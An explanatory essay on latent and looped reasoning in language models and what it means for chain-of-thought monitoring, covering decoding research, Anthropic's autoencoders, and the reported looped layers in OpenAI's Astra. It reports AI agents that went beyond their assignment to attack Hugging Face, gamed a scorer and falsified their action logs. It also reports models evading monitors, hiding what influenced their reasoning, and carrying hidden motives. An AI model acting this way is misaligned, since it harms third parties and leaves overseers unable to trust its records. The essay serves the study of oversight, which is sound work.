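None of the feedback results shows what happens under large-scale reinforcement learning. Many common reinforcement learning methods need to recalculate the probability the model gives to each word of an earlier attempt. An ordinary transformer can do this for all the words at once, but in a full-bandwidth transformer each probability also depends on hidden states that don't appear in the text, so an exact calculation must go through the words one by one. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes came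 very close to the exact calculation on four mathematics solutions, choosing the same next word 99.88% of the time. They had not yet tried reinforcement learning with this shortcut.

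## Could people learn to read the vectors instead?

An observer can try to turn a continuous thought back into words with the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020 for looking inside ordinary transformers. In latent mode, the model skips scoring every token in its vocabulary, but anyone with access to the model can do that separately. They multiply the hidden state by the output matrix *W* and list the tokens with the highest scores, which doesn't affect the model's own computation.

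Hao and colleagues tried reading the vectors in Coconut. One of their word problems came down to 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, which a person can work out as 3 × 180 or as 9 × 60. The top tokens for Coconut's first thought included "180" and "9", the intermediate results of the two routes. The researchers took this as a sign that one thought can hold several solutions, but it was a single example.

### Recovering whole solutions

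In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe of the University of Maryland tested the method on a larger scale. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B. As in other studies, the models rarely needed their latent thoughts for logic puzzles, so the researchers decoded only those from arithmetic problems, which came from an expanded version of GSM8K.

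In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, which takes 10 × 3 = 30 minutes plus 5 × 8 = 40 minutes, or 70 minutes in total. Coconut's first vector had 3 and 10 among its three most likely tokens, and the second had 30 at the top. The fourth had 5 and 8, the fifth had 40 at the top, and the seventh had 70.

To check for such patterns automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the final answer, checking at each step whether the numbers needed for the calculation appear among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors. With Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete valid solution for 65% of the problems the model got right, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, the figures were 8% to 17% and 65% to 71% respectively, because their vectors mostly held results rather than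 the numbers used to calculate them. When they searched for solutions to five other problems, even the best match appeared only 2% to 8% of the time.

An overseer usually won't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover it from the vectors alone. They took the most likely whole number in each vector, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each by changing a number in the question. If a vector holds 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the 10 to 12 should turn the 30 into 36. With Coconut on GPT-2, this method recovered a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three.

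For wrong answers, the success rate was as much as 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, and that a failed decoding could therefore warn of a mistake. But the method worked worst on wrong answers, and an overseer most needs to read the reasoning when something has gone wrong. The method also works only for arithmetic, and the researchers tested it on 460 problems chosen so that no number appeared twice.

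### Does the model use what people can read?

Finding a number in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, therefore combines the logit lens with interventions, in which researchers change a hidden state and see what happens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that their decoded solutions caused the models' answers.

In December 2025, a group that included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran such interventions on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2-1B. They gave it three-step arithmetic problems. For example, if a team of 3 recruits 5 people and then each member recruits 2 more, the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the result of the first step in the third of six vectors and the result of the second step in the fifth.

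The researchers then replaced those vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problems had the same intermediate result, but it fell noticeably when they had a different one, and the model sometimes gave the answer implied by the new intermediate result. It did so far more often than when they inserted a random vector, but still in a minority of cases, probably because the question itself still pointed to the original answer.

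Another test blurred the numbers in the question until the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the model's original thoughts brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact question. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. So the parts people could read seem to account for most of the thoughts' effect on this small model's answers.

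The result may not extend to longer reasoning. Liang and Pan studied CODI on problems with different numbers of steps in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026). According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, they found the intermediate results in problems with fewer than three steps.

Different ways of reading the same thought can also disagree. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues studied when a model settles on an answer, testing Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently from one attempt to the next. At each thought, they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and recorded the smaller one. A score near 0.5 means the model is undecided, and a score near 0 means it has settled on an answer.

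Measuring these probabilities with a fixed answer template gave a low score from the first thought, as if the model had decided at once. Measuring them with a separate probing prompt gave a much higher score, which fell clearly only at the last thought. Anyone monitoring a model for the moment it decides to do something would have to know which measurement to trust.

Other researchers have trained decoders to produce full sentences. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports a decoder that recovered the correct mathematical steps but sometimes changed details, writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls these errors inconsequential, which is fair for a word problem, but such errors would matter more if investigators wanted to know whom an AI agent had planned to deceive.

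*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that handles both images and text and learns to put its own continuous thoughts into words. This is difficult because, as the paper notes, nobody has a correct translation of a continuous thought to train on or compare with. The more optimistic *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that adjusting latent states along directions found by probes improved the reasoning of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and concludes that the vectors are meaningful and steerable. Steering a model towards better answers is useful evidence, but it doesn't fully show what the model is thinking.

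### Reading a loop partway through

In a looped model, an observer can inspect the hidden state after every layer of every loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states with the ordinary logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's two final layers.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) used the coda to decode Huginn's states after each loop as it worked on sums with one-digit answers. When Huginn got a sum wrong, the correct digit didn't rise steadily in the rankings from loop to loop, and the decoded states drifted without settling on it. Correct answers showed a different pattern, and the paper concluded from this difference that the states reflect meaningful reasoning.

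How readable the states are depends partly on training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared Huginn with Ouro, a looped model whose training also scored its predictions at the end of each loop. On eight prompts, the top token decoded from Huginn's loops matched the word it went on to write at 15% to 25% of positions, at every depth. Ouro's matched at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of loops, where training had scored its predictions, but at only 1% to 7% in between. In the middle layers of Qwen, an ordinary transformer, the match rate never exceeded 9%.

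According to the study, this is because Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the output layer had to work with states from every depth. Developers might therefore be able to make looped models easier to read. But this test measures only whether a state already points to the next word, which might not reveal a plan to deceive someone later.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

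The logit lens gives a list of single tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, describes a method that turns a vector from inside a model into a short passage of English. It uses two more copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives the vector and writes an explanation. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to recreate the vector. If *h* is the original vector, *V* the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, training reduces the average of

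‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The idea is that an explanation good enough to rebuild the vector must contain much of the vector's information. Nobody has to know the correct explanation in advance. This is an advantage over activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's vectors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained.

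*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this formula forces the explanation to be readable, so the two copies could invent a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. When they paraphrased the explanations, reordered them or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the explanations seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

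The measure of success was the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstructions captured. Guessing the average vector every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

To test whether the explanations described something the model used, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model in the direction of the difference between them. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This kind of steering worked about half the time.

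The method has also revealed things that models didn't write down. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

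Because no one can check these figures against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them by changing conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. When they made test scenarios more realistic, for example, the measured suspicion fell, as expected.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators tried to identify the motive without access to the training data that had created it. Those using the autoencoder succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but those using other tools for studying the model's internals succeeded in less than 3%.

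The explanations often contain false details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic can catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the text the model was reading, but it has no such record for claims about the model's private reasoning. A model that reasoned entirely in vectors would leave less text to compare with.

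Cost is another obstacle, because the autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each vector it explains. At 200 tokens per vector, explaining Coconut's six thoughts on a GSM8K problem would take 1,200 tokens, whereas GPT-2's written solutions averaged 25. A company that switched to vectors to save money would lose the savings if it tried to read all of them this way. Anthropic calls the method impractical for reading every token of a long transcript, but is working to make it cheaper.

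### The case that latent models could be easier to read

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that latent reasoning could make a very capable model easier to oversee than an equally capable one that reasons in text. The post puts the chance that its main point is false at about 80%, and presents the argument partly to invite objections.

The argument starts from the expectation that written reasoning won't stay readable. A model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training it to answer in a certain way can also change how it writes its reasoning. Continuous thoughts look very different from answers, so this training may affect them less. Continuous thoughts may also be more compact than written reasoning. If written reasoning turned into a private language, an observer would have to work out the relationships among many strange tokens, whereas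 a latent model might put a whole idea into one vector that a tool could translate separately from the others.

The CODI experiment gives this some support, since two of the six vectors each held one intermediate result. But a vector can also hold several ideas at once, and the writer considered this the weakest point of the argument. A commenter doubted that latent models compress whole thoughts into single vectors. Li and colleagues found that early thoughts often directly affected much later ones, so reading each vector separately could miss how they interact. The writer also didn't know whether the argument applied to looped models.

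Another commenter objected that having to write tokens forces a model to pass through states that people can understand, and that without this requirement its reasoning could become far more tangled. The commenter also thought nearly all of a model's reasoning already happened in vectors, so researchers would need to learn to read them anyway.

The argument is strongest if written reasoning has already become unreadable. As long as people can still read it, replacing it with vectors would give up a method that works now for one that might work later.

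### Why larger models may be harder to read

Coconut and CODI both learned to reason from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts contained familiar intermediate results. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* found that decoders trained on ordinary text read CODI's thoughts better than decoders trained on the thoughts themselves, which suggests that the thoughts had stayed close to the model's representations of text.

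Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may come from this training, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. The write-up of the CODI intervention experiment raises a similar concern about reinforcement learning without a teacher that writes in words. A model trained that way would have less reason to organise its thoughts around human concepts, and some of its concepts might have no short equivalent in English.

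There are already signs that the vectors are harder to read in slightly larger models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's answers for which they could recover and check a solution fell by as much as 49 percentage points. CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points, but its thoughts on Llama spread their probability more widely, and it took about 5,000 tokens to cover as much probability as ten did in the other models. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and even the larger model is much smaller than the ones companies sell.

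### The disagreement of September 2026

The question became urgent in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI's Astra used looped layers. The OpenAI researcher known as roon argued on social media that written reasoning was at best a by-product of current training methods and would eventually stop being useful for oversight. roon thought it was essential to keep some way of monitoring models, and predicted that within a year, monitoring their internals would be at least as good as reading the chain of thought in every respect. roon added that this wasn't the official position of OpenAI's alignment team.

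Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research didn't expect strong, working interpretability within a year. He pointed out that reading a model's internals could still become more useful than reading its chain of thought, as roon predicted, if the chain of thought lost nearly all its value. Overseers would then know less than before.

Nanda, who had helped show that people could partly read CODI's latent reasoning, called it "total bullshit" to say that losing readable reasoning didn't matter because interpretability would make up for it, or because the reasoning was already useless. He wrote that the chain of thought was the best current tool for both safety and interpretability, and that losing it would be a major tragedy. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice the effective depth of GPT-4, but he feared a gradual move towards many more loops.

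The published evidence supports Greenblatt and Nanda's view of how much these tools could do in 2026. Researchers could recover simple arithmetic from small latent models, and Anthropic's method could suggest what a large model was thinking, but neither approach could replace a readable record of long reasoning. In early December, roon's forecast still had about nine months left.

Greenblatt also found it "spooky" to depend on AIs to decode other AIs' vectors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave an activation oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so it fails to report information it is supposed to reveal. An overseer who relied on such an oracle would have to check the oracle as well as the model.

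## What happened when OpenAI's Astra model was reported to use looped layers?

The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The article cited an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, who said that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once per token. The source said the technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The article described OpenAI's use of the technique as "limited", as Gizmodo noted. The reporters wrote that the drawback wasn't necessarily a significant issue in Astra, but that people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

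The idea was old, as flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* pointed out. The news was that a leading company had apparently put it into its best model. The 2025 joint statement on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues had cited a paper on a similar technique. Constantin (2026) observed in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the statement, which called for developers to evaluate and report how well overseers can monitor their models.

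OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the model's hacking ability and safeguards, on the same day as the report. The post didn't mention looped layers. In it, OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" to catch Astra if it acted without authorisation. OpenAI was therefore planning to rely more on written reasoning while others were accusing the company of weakening that reasoning.

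### The first reactions

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He acknowledged that the details weren't public and that the amount of opaque reasoning seemed limited, so Astra would still depend on written reasoning to some extent. He worried most that OpenAI would scale the technique up until its models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

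Kahn quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who also made his criticism conditional on the report being true. If it was, Adler wrote, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The red line was a norm among researchers that nobody could enforce.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that he had expected that if very powerful AIs arrived soon, they would probably be misaligned, but their written reasoning would provide plenty of evidence of it. That evidence might have persuaded companies and governments to respond. Without it, he wrote, investigators would have to trust an AI's own account of what it had been thinking. He also noted that the fictional company in *AI 2027* doesn't adopt neuralese until March 2027, six months later.

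Others disagreed about how much the design mattered. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that it would let OpenAI add many more loops, which would destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. The researcher xuan thought people were overreacting, since looping lets a model do more in each forward pass, much as extra layers would. xuan promised to reconsider if Astra did the work of around 100 passes before each token, but thought such a model would be too hard to train. They disagreed mostly about how many loops Astra used or would soon use, and The Information's report gave no number.

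### What the Hugging Face investigators had needed

Greenblatt had a recent reason to value written reasoning. Six days before the report, he and two METR staff members had published the results of an inquiry into an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI had given a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not one of the models involved.

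METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. One of their seven questions was how the agents' reasoning had developed during the incident.

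The agents' messages and actions showed that they had attacked Hugging Face, and their chains of thought helped explain why. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program that would score them. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

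At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. Someone who saw only the tampering might have concluded that the agents were hiding from their human overseers.

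Some of the tampering worked, and in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of commands and their results was partly false. The investigators found only small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better falsifications. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. One even wrote in its reasoning that a test had succeeded, so the written reasoning was more trustworthy on this point than the record of actions.

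After the Astra report, Greenblatt wrote that having no written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* He added that if the agents had been able to reason at length in vectors, they could have planned an elaborate false record without any sign of it in their text.

Readable reasoning had not prevented the attack, however. Hashim reports that many people thought OpenAI could have stopped it much sooner by monitoring the agents' reasoning better. The transcripts were so long that the investigators later had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services. The public saw much less of the reasoning, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts.

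### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

Pachocki replied about four hours after The Information's report. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He presumably meant the depth of a single forward pass, since a chain of calculations that ran through the written text would grow with every word. If so, his figure is close to opaque serial depth.

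OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 but never published its number of layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could run up to 200 for each token, and very different designs would fit within that limit.

| Possible design | Different layers | Layers run per token |
|---|---:|---:|
| No loops, twice as deep as GPT-4 | 200 | 200 |
| All layers run twice | 100 | 200 |
| 20 layers run once, 20 run nine times | 40 | 200 |
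| 20 layers run once, 40 run twice | 60 | 100 |

The third design loops heavily but is no deeper than the first, which doesn't loop. The fourth also loops but is only as deep as GPT-4. We can therefore use Pachocki's figure to limit how many sequential steps Astra can take before it writes something, but not to work out how many times it repeats a layer.

Even at the limit, Astra would be far from neuralese as *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines it. At five major operations per layer, 200 layers would perform 1,000 operations in sequence, a tenth of that post's threshold. The rule of thumb from Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth of 200 × 86 = 17,200, using the same vector size and text length as the earlier calculation for a 100-layer model. That is about as deep as the deepest open models they found that reason in text.

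The figure also appears to rule out long chains of vectors passed from one token to the next, as in Coconut. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra has to use its chain of thought to carry results through any long piece of reasoning. Hashim similarly concluded that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

Pachocki didn't disclose GPT-4's depth, the number of loops in Astra or the share of its layers that loop. He also didn't say whether the number of loops can vary by task, and if so, whether his figure was the maximum or an average. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how Astra differs from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could in principle be four times as deep as Sol, because "within a factor of two" would allow Sol to be half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep. The statement also covered only present models, so it placed no limit on the depth of the next one.

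### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post, which doesn't mention loops. Kahn's article comes closest to a confirmation. It paraphrases Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of the looped architecture so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

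Other employees' statements were hard to reconcile. Joshua Achiam would neither confirm nor deny the report, and objected to news stories that reveal how companies build their models. Micah Carroll denied that OpenAI was using neuralese. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 joint statement, wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the AI era. He added that "this day is not today".

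Taken literally, Korbak's remark contradicts the report, since a looped transformer is a kind of recurrent model. But he may have meant only designs with long chains of hidden reasoning. If so, he and Carroll could both be right even if Astra repeats some of its layers a few times.

The claim that Astra has looped layers therefore relies on one anonymous source, supported by Kahn's account and the lack of a denial. Pachocki's statement is the only basis for the claim that Astra isn't much deeper than GPT-4. Neither claim came with evidence that an outsider could check.

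### Relief and continuing worry

Larsen softened his view after reading Pachocki's reply. He called it "great news" that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed, and now thought opaque serial depth had increased only slightly. He still wanted companies to go no further in this direction until they had much better tools for aligning and understanding their models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but called the direction worrying. He wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Some people objected to any step in that direction. Hashim describes them as wanting a firm norm that no company should ever give up monitorability for better performance. Such a norm is harder to defend once a leading company appears to have broken it.

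Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had predicted that OpenAI would say it was using only a little neuralese and that the chain of thought was not too badly affected, and would then keep increasing the amount because there was no obvious place to stop. OpenAI's reply roughly matched the first half of his prediction. Whether the second half proves right depends on the models that come after Astra.

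Extra loops may bring less and less benefit, which is one reason to doubt a rapid move away from readable reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.46, which means a second run of a block is worth about 0.38 of a new block. The third and fourth runs add about 0.26 each, and the next four about 0.18 each, although every run takes the same amount of computation. Better designs can raise the exponent, though, and if OpenAI finds one in which later loops are worth nearly as much as the first, it will have a stronger reason to add them.

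### The system card of 3 September

Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document on its safety tests. Its training section describes how the model learns to reason but doesn't describe the model's layers. The card discloses much more about monitorability, and lists its decline since Sol among the most important things to know about the launch.

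To measure monitorability, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and had Sol monitor its attempts. Sol had to answer a question about each attempt, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scored Sol on how often it caught the behaviour and how often it correctly reported its absence, so flagging every attempt would score badly. Sol's scores depended on what it could see.

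| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths |
| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

The improvement in the middle row was partly real. On some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged a hint more often than Sol's did. On others, OpenAI attributed Astra's higher score to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

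Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed for the longer ones in three of the test settings. This part of the result is more hopeful because a developer can make a model reason for longer.

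In two settings, however, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote at length. In one, health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the opinion. Asking for more text wouldn't solve that problem, because Astra's reasoning was already long and still omitted the opinion's influence.

OpenAI also found that Astra could control the content of its chain of thought much better than earlier models. When its chains were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions such as avoiding certain words 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors in tests, Astra did so more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

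OpenAI wrote that if future models showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it didn't define the limit.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. But weaker monitoring makes such results harder to trust, since a tester is less likely to notice when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the card, in which it warned that a lack of observed failures didn't prove Astra reliable in every setting and said readers should consider the alignment results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

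### Half an hour of mathematics without notes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra could solve mathematics competition problems when it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, an almost ninefold increase in one generation.

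The institute warned that contamination might have inflated the figure. If some of the problems or their solutions were in Astra's training data, it could have recalled answers instead of working them out. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on new problems, because OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. The evidence that this ability increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increased.

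The finding matters for oversight because Astra doesn't have to write down what it can work out in one pass. On such tasks, a monitor may have only the model's actions to examine. But solving a half-hour mathematics problem isn't the same as planning to deceive someone, and the institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors. It had limited time and could not complete tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

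The institute also had limited access to the model's reasoning, however readable it was. OpenAI gives outside users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in the institute's long simulated cyberattacks.

### Did the loops cause the decline?

In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that the changes in the model's control over its chain of thought were "not differentially due to any architectural changes". This denial doesn't cover the shorter chains of thought or the jump in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak went further on social media, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture.

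The narrow denial also does not rule out an indirect effect. OpenAI found that control over the chain of thought had risen together with the ability to work without one. More depth in each pass could plausibly increase that ability, so looping could have contributed to both. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much, if at all, looping contributed.

According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this wasn't intentional. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Looping was not among the three causes he gave.

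Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also thought the link to looping was weak. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less often, so it writes a shorter chain of thought. Raschka compared two models from OpenAI's previous generation, Sol and Luna. Luna needs 80% more tokens to perform about as well, yet nobody had called Sol less interpretable for writing less. Greater capability is a good explanation for Astra's shorter chains of thought, but it doesn't explain the health questions, where Astra's reasoning remained less revealing than Sol's at the same length.

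Pachocki's figure offers some support for OpenAI's position. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone is unlikely to explain how much more it can do in one pass, because GPT-4 could do very little in one pass. Most of the improvement since 2023 probably came from newer models learning to do more with each layer. The jump from Sol to Astra is harder to explain, because OpenAI hasn't said how deep Sol is.

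OpenAI could help settle the question by running Astra with fewer loops, if its design allows it, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn, and repeating the tests without written reasoning. A sharp fall in the 30.9-minute estimate would suggest that the loops caused much of the increase, although a model trained with loops might also do badly with fewer of them for other reasons. A fairer test would compare Astra with a similar model that OpenAI had trained without loops from the start, but training one at that scale would be very expensive.

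## Would written reasoning have stayed readable anyway?

People who worried about latent reasoning assumed that a model's text would keep showing what the model was thinking as long as companies had it reason in text. By late 2026, good evidence contradicted this. Astra, which reportedly loops some of its layers, was harder to monitor than its predecessor Sol. But OpenAI found that ordinary steps in improving a model, such as training it to predict text more accurately, also make its reasoning harder to monitor.

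### Reasoning a model needs to write down

A strong model asked to multiply 7 by 8 may write "7 × 8 = 56" before it answers, although it could have answered correctly without writing that down. If it has to multiply two ten-digit numbers, it will probably get the answer wrong unless it writes down the partial results, because a single forward pass allows too few steps.

The case for chain-of-thought monitoring is strongest for hard problems. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that the more severe risks from AI require advanced capabilities, and that a model able to cause such harm would probably be doing sophisticated planning. If that planning is too long for one forward pass, the model has to do it in text, where a monitor can look for it.

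Reasoning that a model writes only out of habit is weaker evidence, because further training can remove the habit without making the model less capable. Finding nothing suspicious in that reasoning is also less reassuring. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a task involve a plan to cheat, and that a monitor never flags an honest attempt. If the model needs to write its plans down and the monitor catches 98% of them, an unflagged attempt has about a 0.1% chance of involving a plan to cheat. If the model writes them down only out of habit and the monitor catches 60%, the chance is about 2%.

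In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki described OpenAI's approach in similar terms. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to supervise its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. He acknowledged that this wouldn't make a model write down bad tendencies that don't depend on the chain of thought, but it could let OpenAI monitor the extra capability that comes from reasoning.

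Experiments on faithfulness fit this distinction. Anthropic had found in tests that models often use a hint without mentioning it. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, using 11 models from six families, and confirmed that this happens mostly on easy tasks. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. A simple hint gives the answer away, so the model has nothing to work out and no need to write about it.

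Even when a model has to write, it may not have to write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post from September 2026, compares the chain of thought to the notebook of a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read it. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train schedules and the price of eggs. Likewise, an AI agent planning sabotage could use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of the work and do the rest within single forward passes. The more a model can do without writing, the more it could leave out, and the UK AI Security Institute had just found that Astra could do far more without writing than Sol could.

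### OpenAI's tests of December 2025

The early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, to measure how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour. Some evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

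The score, which *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, calls g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.25.

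OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The main exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can see that a model is changing its behaviour to please the user. Monitorability on that test was very low, so the blind spot in Astra's reasoning about health questions was not entirely new.

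OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI still saw ways more training could reduce it. A limit on length encourages a model to reason less, and the model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. Training noise could also make the reasoning text drift.

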